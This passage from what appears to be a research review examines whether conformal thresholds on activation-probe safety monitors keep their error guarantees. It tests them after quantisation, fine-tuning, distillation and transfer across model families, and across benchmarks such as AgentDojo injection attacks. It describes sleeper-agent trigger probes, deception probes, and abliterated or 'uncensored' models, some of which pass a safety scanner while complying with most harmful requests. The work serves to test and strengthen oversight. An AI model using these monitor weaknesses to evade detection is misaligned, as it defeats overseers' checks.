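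Each independent case is a task template, because readings of the activations from the same template tend to resemble one another. The shortage of independent cases is easy to overlook because the test runs alone produced 2,237 readings.

Ordinary split conformal prediction would have allowed a threshold at both budgets, since it needs only 19 safe cases to keep the average false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 23 safe scores would have given 91% confidence that the false-alarm rate was at most 10%, and 69% confidence that it was at most 5%. Some operators might accept 91% confidence, but Gao had fixed the 95% requirement in advance, and relaxing it after seeing the shortage of safe cases would have undermined the protocol.

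### Poor separation

The refusal benchmark had 372 safe requests for calibration, so a shortage of data was not the main problem. At the 5% false-alarm budget, the probe caught 71.9% of refusals, and detection rose only to 74.8% when Gao removed the margin for 95% confidence. Most of the missed refusals therefore score no higher than the top few per cent of other requests, and more calibration data would not help the probe catch them. The margin mattered more at the 10% budget. Detection reached 81.3% without it, but the false-alarm rate was 11.4%, above the budget.

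The benchmark's training data include 207 of the 969 test requests, which might have inflated these results. On the other 762, detection was slightly lower, at 70.7% and 76.6% for the two budgets.

For high-stakes requests, it is harder to tell whether poor separation or scarce data limited detection. With 69 safe cases, the 5% threshold had to be the highest safe score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of only 1 in 70. The 10% threshold was the third-highest safe score, and it caught 64.6% of high-stakes requests with a false-alarm rate of 2.0%. With more calibration cases, Gao could probably have used a similar threshold at the 5% budget.

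Gao also retrained the refusal probe to target the high scores, aiming for good performance at false-alarm rates between 0% and 10% instead of across the whole range. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% false-alarm budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had seen the test results before retraining the probe, so this experiment was exploratory. A separate version for the 5% budget lowered detection from the original probe's 71.9% to 57.4%.

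### A threshold that did not transfer

AgentDojo had enough safe cases for calibration. At the 10% budget, Gao set the threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 safe scores, which gave 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was at most 8.92%. In the test, 14 of 75 safe cases (18.67%) set off an alarm. If the calibration and test cases had been independent draws from one distribution, about four alarms would have been expected. The probability of 14 or more, allowing for chance variation in the threshold, would have been 0.0017.

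Calibration and test used the same model, attack and probe, but different user tasks. Gao concludes that the two sets of cases came from different distributions. Clustering may also have contributed, because cases built on the same user task could have similar scores, while the calculation treats all cases as independent. Under either explanation, the conditions for the guarantee did not hold.

The problem did not appear at the 5% budget, where the threshold was the second-highest calibration score and the same 75 cases set off no alarms. When Gao recalibrated the monitor that combined text and activations, its false-alarm rate at the 10% budget was 10.6% for sets of five attempts and 20.0% for sets of ten. With single attempts, this monitor detected anywhere from 0% to 96% of unsafe cases at the 10% budget, depending on the random seed. These samples are small, but the differences are large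 enough that a result for ten attempts cannot be assumed to hold for one.

Errors also varied between groups of tasks. At the 5% budget, every detection came from tasks that used the messaging service Slack. The text monitor's false-alarm rate on those tasks was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall. A guarantee for one model is still an average over its tasks, so an operator who uses the model mostly for one kind of task may see a very different error rate.

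In the AgentDojo test, a threshold with a valid proof produced nearly twice the permitted false alarms, even though the model had not changed. This was a single test with one attack, one small model and one layer, so it can't show how often thresholds fail to transfer.

### Limiting missed detections

Gao's thresholds limit false alarms, but how many unsafe cases they catch depends on the probe. Schirmer and colleagues can also limit missed detections, which are unsafe texts that never set off an alarm. Their monitor scores a text step by step and raises an alarm at the first step whose score crosses a threshold. They set the threshold with the split conformal rule, using the most suspicious step's score as the score for the whole text. A stricter version controls the missed-detection rate with a stated confidence.

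Schirmer and colleagues tested the limit on missed detections with mathematics problems, where a wrong answer counted as "unsafe". They used Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The missed-detection rate stayed within its target for both models. When the target was strict, the monitor flagged many correct answers, more often for Claude than for Mistral.

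The scores in this test came from a separate model trained to grade steps of mathematical reasoning. In a test that limited false alarms instead, Schirmer and colleagues tried a signal from Mistral itself, the lowest probability it gave to any token in a step. This signal takes almost no extra computation, but it comes from the model's output rather than its activations. With a false-alarm target of about 30%, it detected around half of the wrong answers, while the grading model detected over 90%.

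The same calibration would work with scores from a probe. Under the earlier simplifying assumption that scores follow bell curves, a probe with the AUROC of Gao's refusal probe would flag about 31% of safe cases at a 5% missed-detection rate. A probe with the AUROC of the main AgentDojo probe would flag about 67%.

Schirmer and colleagues also compared the single threshold with e-valuators, which are more elaborate monitors. An e-valuator estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be for a wrong answer than for a correct one. In theory, one version limits the false alarm rate however long the text runs, but for Mistral its rate exceeded both the 5% and the 10% targets. This is probably because the proof assumes the exact likelihood ratio, which the researchers had to estimate, whereas a threshold based on ranks doesn't need the ratio.

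All of these methods count an alarm as a detection even if it comes too late to be useful. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) measures when alarms occur for probes that detect a model's output degenerating into a repetitive loop. On a Mistral model, the probes detected 99% of failures, but the median first alarm came after the loop had started. On Llama and Apertus models, they gave warning before most loops. A laboratory that needs early warning can treat late alarms as misses and calibrate on the highest score before each failure begins, but it then has to label where each failure in the calibration set starts.

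### Predicting behaviour and labels

Ashok and May aimed for 90% accuracy on their probes' confident predictions. Besides refusals of malicious requests, they tested whether Llama3.1-8B would decline to answer an unanswerable question, break a required format or give a low-confidence answer.

| Behaviour | Share of cases with a confident prediction | Accuracy of those predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer, two datasets | Over 15% and 44% | Over 90% |
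| Failing to produce the required JSON format | Over 8% on two datasets, none on a third | At least 84% |
| Giving a low-confidence answer | Typically about 4% | Described as high |

The 84% is below the 90% target, which Ashok and May's threshold rule does not guarantee. The rule picks the lowest confidence level that reaches 90% on the validation data, so it tends to pick levels that got there partly by luck. This matters most when few predictions are confident.

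The probes' accuracy was close to chance when predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can only find information that the activations already encode clearly. Calibration can make such a probe abstain more often, but it cannot add information that the probe failed to find.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad calibrated prediction sets instead of a single alarm. They trained three linear classifiers on each model to recognise statements that are true, false or neither. The "neither" statements are about invented cities, medicines and words, which the model cannot have learned about. The method, called sAwMIL, uses the activations at every token, converts the three classifiers' scores into probabilities and returns a conformal prediction set.

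They also tested simpler probes trained only to separate true statements from false ones. They added conformal prediction to these probes and counted a statement as "neither" unless its prediction set contained exactly one label. The simpler probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false. Conformal prediction can measure uncertainty only through the probe's score, which had no separate region for statements that are neither true nor false.

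sAwMIL did better on average across the 16 models, which had between about 3 and 14 billion parameters. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of how well predicted labels agree with true ones. A high coefficient shows that a probe is accurate, but not that its prediction sets contain the right label as often as the guarantee requires.

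### The same model on unfamiliar questions

Three of the studies calibrate and test on the same model, using different questions. To save computation, Ashok and May's system skipped generating the reasoning when a probe was confident about the answer the model would eventually give, and returned that answer directly. Across 27 datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average and never reduced accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points.

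They then left out one dataset at a time from the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, training and calibrating the probe on the others. On the left-out datasets, the system saved 81% of the computation and lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy on average. This is a good result for saving computation, but it doesn't show whether 90% of the confident predictions still matched the model's answers. When the model is wrong, a probe can mispredict its answer and still return the correct one. The system even improved accuracy on several of the 27 datasets.

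Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested each probe on the subjects it was not trained on, for example by applying a probe for city locations to medical statements. sAwMIL transferred better than the simpler probes, which often lost much of their accuracy. These results are for classification, not for the error rate of the prediction sets.

Wang and colleagues measured the error rate itself. They sampled several answers to each question from the model and scored them partly by layer-wise information, which measures how much the question helps the model to predict the answer at each layer. For layer ℓ, question x and answer y, the contribution is

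I_ℓ = H_ℓ(y without x) − H_ℓ(y given x),

where H_ℓ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens when the researchers pass that layer's activations through the model's output step. They add up the contributions of all layers and rescale the total among the sampled answers to the same question. The final score gives equal weight to this quantity and to the share of samples that gave the answer.

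When calibration and test questions came from the same benchmark, the error rate stayed below its target on all five models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the average error rates were 8.7%, 16.9% and 23.7% for targets of 10%, 20% and 30%. The last figure is further below its target than is normal for split conformal prediction with this much data, possibly because of ties between scores.

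Wang and colleagues then calibrated on one subject and tested on another. The average error rate was 11.9%, compared with 14.4% for a competing method that relied on the model's outputs. The prediction sets were also smaller, averaging 1.80 answers instead of 2.17. The error rate was lower for all five models and for most pairs of subjects. This suggests that internal signals can make a conformal method less sensitive to a change of subject. However, half of the score came from answer frequency, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the guarantee holds when the subject changes.

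Their method is also limited by the answers it samples. If none of them is correct, no prediction set drawn from them can contain a correct answer. If this happens for 12% of questions, for example, neither calibration nor a better internal signal can bring the error rate down to 10%.

### How much a passed test proves

The main AgentDojo probe produced no false alarms in 75 safe cases at the 5% budget. If those cases were independent, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.9% at 95% confidence.

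Checking a limit on missed detections in the same way requires a second set of unsafe cases, ideally from the tasks the model will face in use. The test then gives a bound for those tasks that holds even if the calibration cases were unrepresentative, which randomly splitting one collection in two can't provide.

None of the five studies limits a probe's missed-detection rate and then tests that limit on new tasks. Gao's probes use activations, but their thresholds limit false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues limit missed detections, but the errors are mathematical and the scores come from another model. Combining the two approaches would require enough independent unsafe cases from the target model, but no new theory.

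These designs also cannot show whether a threshold would work on another model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad covered 16 models, but they trained and calibrated a new probe on each. To test whether a threshold still works after a model is updated, researchers need to apply the same probe and threshold to the updated model.

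## Experiments: the probe stays fixed and the model changes

To test directly whether a calibration still holds after a model changes, researchers would set a threshold on the old model, run the new model on cases from the same source and count the errors at the old threshold. Most of the experiments below report only the AUROC on the new model. A fall in AUROC shows that the scores have changed, but scores can also change without affecting the AUROC. If every score rose by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but the error rates at a fixed threshold could change a great deal.

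### The same weights under different settings

An operator can change a model's output without further training, by quantising the model or changing its temperature. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, which saves memory. Temperature flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities. The software divides each possible token's raw score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly.

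Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated prediction sets under one combination of numerical precision and temperature and used them under another. They tested eight small models on four benchmarks with fixed lists of answers, using 12 combinations of three precision levels and four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The error target was 10%, and the calibration and test questions came from the same benchmark. The score was one minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so it came from the model's output rather than its activations.

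The table shows average error rates for models running with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5.

| Benchmark | Calibrated under the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 9.8% | 36.1% | 49.2% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 8.8% | 17.3% | 21.1% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic classification) | 9.9% | 13.7% | 17.3% |
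| MobileActions (phone commands) | 9.9% | 10.3% | 11.8% |

Temperature can do this in a simple case. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the raw score of the correct one is 1 lower than that of the wrong one. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 38% at a temperature of 2, but only 12% at 0.5. It prefers the wrong answer at both temperatures, but a threshold calibrated at the higher one might include the correct answer in the prediction set at 38% and exclude it at 12%.

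Doula and Mühlhäuser also pooled calibration cases from all 12 settings, which guarantees a 10% error rate on average over the settings but not in each one. With 4-bit weights on MMLU-Pro, the error rate averaged 10.3% over the four temperatures but was 31.4% at a temperature of 0.5.

If the operator can list every possible setting in advance, they can get a stronger guarantee by calibrating separately under each setting and using the most cautious of the resulting thresholds. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that the error limit then holds under every setting on the list, without assuming that the setting is drawn at random. The more cautious threshold causes more false alarms or, in this experiment, larger prediction sets. For Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit weights on MMLU-Pro, the average set grew from 6.2 answers to 8.6.

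These results only partly apply to probes. Temperature acts after the model's last layer, so it can't affect a probe that reads the prompt, but it can change the answer that other probes read. Quantisation changes the activations, but Doula and Mühlhäuser average over changes in both temperature and quantisation, so their results don't show how much of the error comes from quantisation alone.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning

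*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) compares how quantisation and further training affect probes. Duan trained four kinds of linear probe on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied the frozen probes to updated versions of the same models. The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt. Three kinds were for detecting harmful requests, high-stakes requests and personal information, respectively. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, was for separating safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test set in which safe prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" contain the same alarming words as unsafe ones.

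Duan tested twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantisation and seven were fine-tuning with adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay frozen. Three adapters were trained for general instruction following, safe behaviour and the removal of personal information, and Duan tested each both as an add-on and merged into the model's weights. The seventh fine-tuning update was a safety adapter trained with QLoRA, a method that trains an adapter on top of a quantised model.

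Duan repeated every test at six layers and with five versions of each probe, which produced 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe version. Duan calls each combination a cell. The last column of the table, which is not from Duan, shows the missed-detection rate for the idealised probe if its AUROC fell from 0.98 by the median amount and only the unsafe scores moved. The probe's threshold originally misses 5% of unsafe cases.

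| Update | Updated models | Median change in AUROC | Cells where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Idealised missed-detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 4 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPTQ or AWQ (other ways to quantise weights) | 2 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 7% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 1 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 7% |
| Adapter as an add-on | 6 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 18% |
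| Adapter merged into the weights | 6 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 18% |
| Adapter trained on a quantised model | 2 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 25% |

Large falls occurred in 1.9% of all quantisation cells, and no quantised model pushed a probe's AUROC below 0.70. Each type of adapter fine-tuning did so in 13.75% of cells. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage came from the training, not from how the operator ran the model.

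This evidence is less precise than it looks from the number of cells. Duan gives a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 47% for the rate of large falls with add-on adapters, but that interval treats 720 cells as independent when they come from only six fine-tuned models. All 2,520 cells come from 21 updated versions of two original models. The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is probably real, because it is large and appears in both models, but the 43% rate is a poor estimate of how often a probe would fail on a third model.

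The monitors differed a good deal. These figures cover all updates, including quantisation.

| Monitor | Cells where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms | Median change in detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points |
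| High-stakes requests | 21.0% | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points |
| XSTest prompts | 7.9% | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |

The high-stakes monitor's AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. This is another case where a small change in overall ranking came with a large change among the highest scores. The 1% figures are noisy, though, because each test set had at most about 150 safe prompts, so one or two of them determined the threshold.

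Detection at a fixed 1% false-alarm rate measures how many unsafe cases the monitor could catch on the updated model if someone adjusted the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%. An operator who left the threshold alone could miss more unsafe cases or get more false alarms, depending on which way the scores had moved.

### Predicting and repairing the damage

Duan tested whether a laboratory could predict which probes would deteriorate before running the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the monitor, the layer and the geometry of the original model's activations. When a whole family of updates was missing from the training data, the best predictor's ranking of the cells correlated at 0.72 with the true ranking, compared with 0.58 for a lookup table of past averages. When the model was new, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, a smaller gap than Duan had set in advance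 as the criterion for success.

A laboratory with a new target model faces this last case. The test was hard because the study had only two models, so each predictor could learn from only one. Duan recommends the predictor only for deciding which monitors to check first. Even a much better one could not replace calibration, because it would put no limit on the monitors' error rates.

When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The information was still in the activations, but the old probe's direction was slightly off.

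This suggests a repair that needs no labels. The laboratory runs the old and new versions of the model on the same prompts and fits a map A that turns the new activations h′(x) into approximations of the old ones. It then applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations:

s′(x) = w · A(h′(x)) + b.

Duan tried this on 216 cells, of which 111 had deteriorated enough to need repair, and counted all 111 as repaired. The criterion was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but many results were much better. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUROC. After the best repairs, their AUROC was 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. Maps fitted to deliberately mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on a real correspondence between the two versions of the model.

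Duan judged the repair by AUROC alone, so it remains unclear whether the repair restores a calibrated threshold. A perfect map would restore the old activations, scores and error rates. An imperfect one might leave every score half a standard deviation too low. For the idealised probe, the AUROC would still be 0.98, but the monitor would miss 12.6% of unsafe cases instead of 5%, while its false-alarm rate would fall from 8.8% to 3.2%. The laboratory could check for such a shift by comparing old and repaired scores on prompts it hadn't used to fit the map. Agreement on ordinary prompts would be encouraging, but it wouldn't establish that scores on unsafe prompts also agreed.

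### A steady ranking with a moving threshold

Distillation trains a model on text written by a stronger one. DeepSeek used it to make reasoning models, fine-tuning several open base models on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained a probe to detect harmful requests on each of four of these base models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters, using the 450 prompts of XSTest. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: DeepSeek's distilled model and the original developer's instruction-tuned model.

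The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a held-out benchmark, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC, so a laboratory can't measure the angle instead of testing the probe.

These results look much better than Duan's, although distillation changes the model more than training an adapter does. The choice of monitor may explain part of the difference, because the XSTest monitor was also the most stable of Duan's four. Tsatsos also chose layers where the training prompts were easy to separate, whereas Duan's totals include all six layers for every monitor. Together, the two studies suggest that a good probe for alarming requests often keeps its ranking, but they give little evidence about probes for anything else.

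The results were less reassuring at a fixed threshold. Tsatsos used the probe's default threshold of zero, the score at which it estimates a 50% probability that a prompt is unsafe. On the base models, the four probes flagged 29%, 29%, 35% and 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, they flagged between 38% and 68%. The false-alarm rate therefore rose for at least three of the four models, and by at least 26 percentage points for the one that reached 68%. But the AUROC for separating these prompts from toxic ones changed by no more than 0.042 on any distilled model.

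A probe's score depends only on where the activations lie along its weight vector w. If the new model moves every activation by the same vector v, the new score is

w · (h + v) + b = s + w · v.

Every score changes by the same amount, so the ranking of prompts and the AUROC stay the same. The error rates at a fixed threshold change unless w · v is zero. Real successors don't shift all activations equally, but a partial shift of this kind would explain why the ranking held while the flag rates rose.

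These results didn't break a guarantee, because the threshold of zero was an uncalibrated default. But a conformal threshold is also a fixed number, and any calibration that set it at zero would have given the same flag rates. One model's flag rate on benign inputs rose by 26 percentage points, so the distribution of its benign scores shifted by at least 0.26 in total variation. That is about a hundred times the shift of 0.0025 per release that the total-variation bound allowed in the earlier example.

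Since the ranking barely changed, the scores of toxic prompts probably rose too, and the monitor may have missed fewer of them. In that case, a limit on missed detections would have held while a limit on false alarms failed. If a successor model's scores fell instead, the opposite would happen. Neither failure would show up in the AUROC.

Tsatsos also found that thresholds did not carry over between datasets, even when the model stayed the same. On the base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. An operator who changes both the model and the source of prompts could easily attribute a rise in missed detections to the wrong change.

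In a preliminary run, Tsatsos looked at successors trained from the base models only by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Their activations were almost identical to those of the base models, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these successors out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe withstands change. Longer or different reinforcement learning could have larger effects.

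### Probes across model families

Distilled and instruction-tuned models inherit their internal coordinates from the base model, while models from different families have no common origin. An early experiment showed the difference. As Tsatsos recounts, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built "sleeper agents" in 2024, models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. A direction in activation space could detect the trigger, and the same direction worked for sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they had the same base model, but not across base models.

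One remedy is to learn a translation between two models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used ordinary, unlabeled internet text to fit maps between the activations of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Each map multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. If the matrix P and constant c map an activation h in the larger model to the smaller model, a probe from the smaller model gives the score w · (Ph + c) + b. This is a linear function of h, so the transferred probe is a linear probe on the larger model, although it was trained only on the smaller one.

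Chen and colleagues moved probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million in this way. Averaged over eight classification tasks, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on a threshold, so this is slightly better evidence that scores stayed on a common scale. But accuracy can stay the same if false alarms increase and missed detections decrease by the same number, or the reverse.

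The translation was also imperfect. When Chen and colleagues fed translated activations from the larger model into the remaining layers of the smaller one, its prediction loss was 17% higher than usual. In another pair of models, internal features related to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those related to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly, so a successful transfer for one concept is weak evidence that another will transfer well. The two models in each pair also shared training data and a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, which models from different families generally do not.

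In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried to transfer probes across model families by describing activations in a way that does not depend on a model's coordinates. Nyoma gave every model the same 48 neutral prompts and described each new activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for those prompts. Each activation thus becomes a list of 48 numbers, whatever its original length. Nyoma standardised these numbers within each model and trained probes on them to separate honest answers from lies that a role-play prompt had instructed the model to tell.

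The experiment used small models from the Qwen, Phi and SmolLM families. When Nyoma trained a probe on one family and tested it on another, the AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 and averaged 0.933. The average was 0.821 when the test also replaced the role-play with a bluffing game, so the probes are less likely to have only recognised the wording of one prompt.

However, the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so the probe might have detected length instead of deception. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to make the lengths equal. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM still worked, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3 failed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe almost always rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The filler had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations, and Nyoma couldn't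 tell whether the original result depended on length or the padding had made the test invalid. The experiment therefore shows good transfer with matched lengths for only one of the three pairs of model families.

Standardising the scores also makes a threshold's error rates depend on how common unsafe cases are. Half of the cases in the experiment were lies, but in real traffic they might be one in a hundred, which would change the mean and standard deviation used to standardise. Suppose, for simplicity, that a laboratory standardises the idealised probe's scores directly and calibrates a threshold on balanced data to miss 5% of unsafe cases and flag 9% of safe ones. If it restandardises on traffic with 1% unsafe cases and keeps the same numerical threshold, the monitor flags about 52% of safe cases. The missed-detection rate also changes, whereas with a fixed score label shift would leave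 it the same. The laboratory could avoid this by standardising every model on the same set of prompts.

### Which changes call for a new threshold

Quantisation is the change most likely to leave an old threshold usable. The AUROC usually fell only slightly. If only the unsafe scores had moved, a drop that small would raise missed detections by a percentage point or two. The AUROC would not reveal a shift common to all scores, but the operator can check for one by running the same prompts through the model before and after quantisation. If a score typically changes by 0.3 standard deviations and the changes are independent, 100 prompts are enough to estimate the average change to within about 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting a shift from unpaired, unlabelled traffic took tens of thousands of transcripts in the earlier example, because most of the variation there came from differences between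 prompts. The sample has to include unsafe prompts, because their scores could move differently from those of safe prompts.

After adapter fine-tuning or distillation, it is safer to assume that the old threshold has lost its guarantee, even if the AUROC is unchanged. Tsatsos's four distilled models give only a rough idea of how much the false-alarm rate could change. If a fifth model came from the same recipe and its change were exchangeable with the other four, the probability that its change would exceed the largest of theirs would be at most one in five. The laboratory can't reuse the old threshold on a model from another family until it has chosen a common scale for the scores.

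The monitors in these two studies are easy to recalibrate because Duan's and Tsatsos's labels describe the prompt, not the model's behaviour. A request for help with a crime is still harmful after the model has changed, so a laboratory can run its labelled calibration prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold from the new scores. Under its usual conditions, split conformal prediction then applies to the updated model, without any assumption about how the scores changed.

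This shortcut doesn't work when the label describes what the model does, because the updated model may answer honestly where the old one lied, or the reverse. Probes that read the model's response may also be more fragile than probes that read the prompt. In Duan's small check on 12 cells, response probes lost 0.082 in AUROC after an update, while prompt probes lost 0.030. For deception or sabotage, the laboratory has to collect and label new cases from the updated model, or rely on how other models' scores changed.

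## Comparisons across collections of models

To rely on other models, a laboratory needs a collection in which every model has a measured internal score and measured behaviour. Each model counts as one data point, however many prompts it answered. The laboratory can then check whether the score separates safe models from unsafe ones, and how reliably it would detect the next unsafe one.

### A separation score for fourteen models

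*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner), a tool for finding open models whose safety training someone has removed or altered. AMS uses 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as a request to build an explosive device at home and a request to build a birdhouse at home, and calculates a score for harmful content.

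1. Record the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, at layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth.
2. At each layer, subtract the average activation for benign prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result is a direction in activation space.
3. Project every activation onto this direction, and divide the gap between the two groups' averages by their pooled standard deviation.
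4. Keep the layer where this separation is largest.

If the projections were normally distributed, a separation of 3 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.98 and a separation of 4.5 to 0.999. These values measure how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, not whether it refuses the harmful ones.

To measure behaviour, Messenger gave each model 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and searched the start of each answer for refusal phrases. The collection includes ordinary instruction-tuned models, base models without instruction tuning, "uncensored" models fine-tuned to comply, and two "abliterated" models, whose weights were edited to remove the direction associated with refusal.

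| Model | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 8.37 | 3.64–7.95 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| DarkIdol (uncensored Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 4.94 | 2.79–6.50 | 38% |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 4.80 | 2.87–8.01 | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
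| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 4.55 | 3.23–6.70 | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4 (uncensored Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.38 | 0.46–2.39 | 82% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (uncensored Llama 3 8B) | 1.32 | 1.22–4.08 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.48 | 0.52–1.63 | 88% |

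Across the 14 models, those with higher separation tended to comply less. The Pearson correlation, which measures a linear relation, was −0.546 (p = 0.043). The Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, was −0.423 and not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Even if the models were independent, a 95% interval for the Pearson correlation would run from about −0.83 to −0.02, so the relation could be strong or almost absent.

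The correlation also comes entirely from the difference between two groups. Among the six models that complied with at most 57% of requests, the correlation between separation and compliance is 0.04. Among the eight that complied with at least 75%, it is +0.66, so models with higher separation tended to comply slightly more. These samples are tiny, but there is no evidence in them that the score can rank models within either group.

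The separations are uncertain. Messenger resampled the 16 prompt pairs 1,000 times to obtain the intervals in the table and did the same for two other concepts, prompt injection and refusal. Across the 42 combinations of model and concept, the intervals had a median width of 3.36. The published separation for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct lies above its interval, and the published separations for both base models lie below theirs. AMS uses the same 16 pairs to choose the layer, fit the direction and measure the separation, which Messenger says biases high scores upwards.

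### Models that pass and still comply

AMS passes a model with a separation above 3.5 and labels one below 2 as critical. Messenger chose these limits using the same 14 models. A fairer test left out one model at a time, recalculated the limits from the other 13 and predicted the category of the one left out. The predictions were correct for 10 of the 14 models (71%).

Two of the four errors reflect problems with the categories more than with the score. Mistral 7B Instruct counted as an error because it is officially an instruction-tuned model, but it complied with 95% of harmful requests, consistent with its low separation. The score rated the abliterated Llama critical instead of suspicious, which seems fair given its 93% compliance. The other two errors were the abliterated Gemma and DarkIdol, which passed although they complied with almost everything.

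Messenger explains the results by dividing safety modifications into four classes:

- **Training removal.** The base Llama models and the Dolphin models, trained on data without refusals, have separations below 1.5.
- **Abliteration that collapses the separation.** In Llama 3.1 8B, the separation fell from 5.67 to 3.33, and the direction between benign and harmful prompts turned sharply. Its cosine similarity to the original direction fell as low as 0.30, where 1 means no change.
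- **Abliteration that only rotates the direction.** In Gemma 2 9B, the separation barely changed, from 4.66 to 4.54, and the cosine similarity averaged 0.84.
- **Behavioural fine-tuning.** DarkIdol kept both the separation and the direction of its parent model but complied with 97% of harmful requests.

DarkIdol is the most serious exception, because its activations still distinguish harmful requests from benign ones about as well as its parent's do. Messenger measured DarkIdol's separation at layers from 20% to 90% of the model's depth and found no value below 4.01. Messenger suggests that the fine-tuning may have changed only the last layers or the model's output step, but did not test this.

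AMS also checks a model by comparing its direction with that of a clean model from the same family. The model fails if the similarity is below 0.8 or the separation changes by more than 20%. Messenger reports that this check catches the abliterated Gemma, but only because the similarity falls to as little as 0.70 in individual layers. Gemma's average similarity and its change in separation, about 15%, are both within the limits. The check doesn't catch DarkIdol, and it requires a trusted model from the same family, which a laboratory may not have for a new kind of model.

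High separation doesn't require safety training either, so a model can evidently learn to tell explosives from birdhouses without learning to refuse. The base version of Gemma 2 9B, which is not among the 14, has a separation of 5.29, higher than the 4.66 of its instruction-tuned version.

### A conformal limit on missed models

The same table can illustrate a conformal guarantee over models, though Messenger did not calculate one. The monitor flags a model if its separation is at or below a threshold, so it misses unsafe models with higher separation.

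1. Count a model as unsafe if it complies with at least 75% of harmful requests. This gives n = 8 unsafe models and 6 safe ones, and any cut-off from 58% to 75% would give the same groups.
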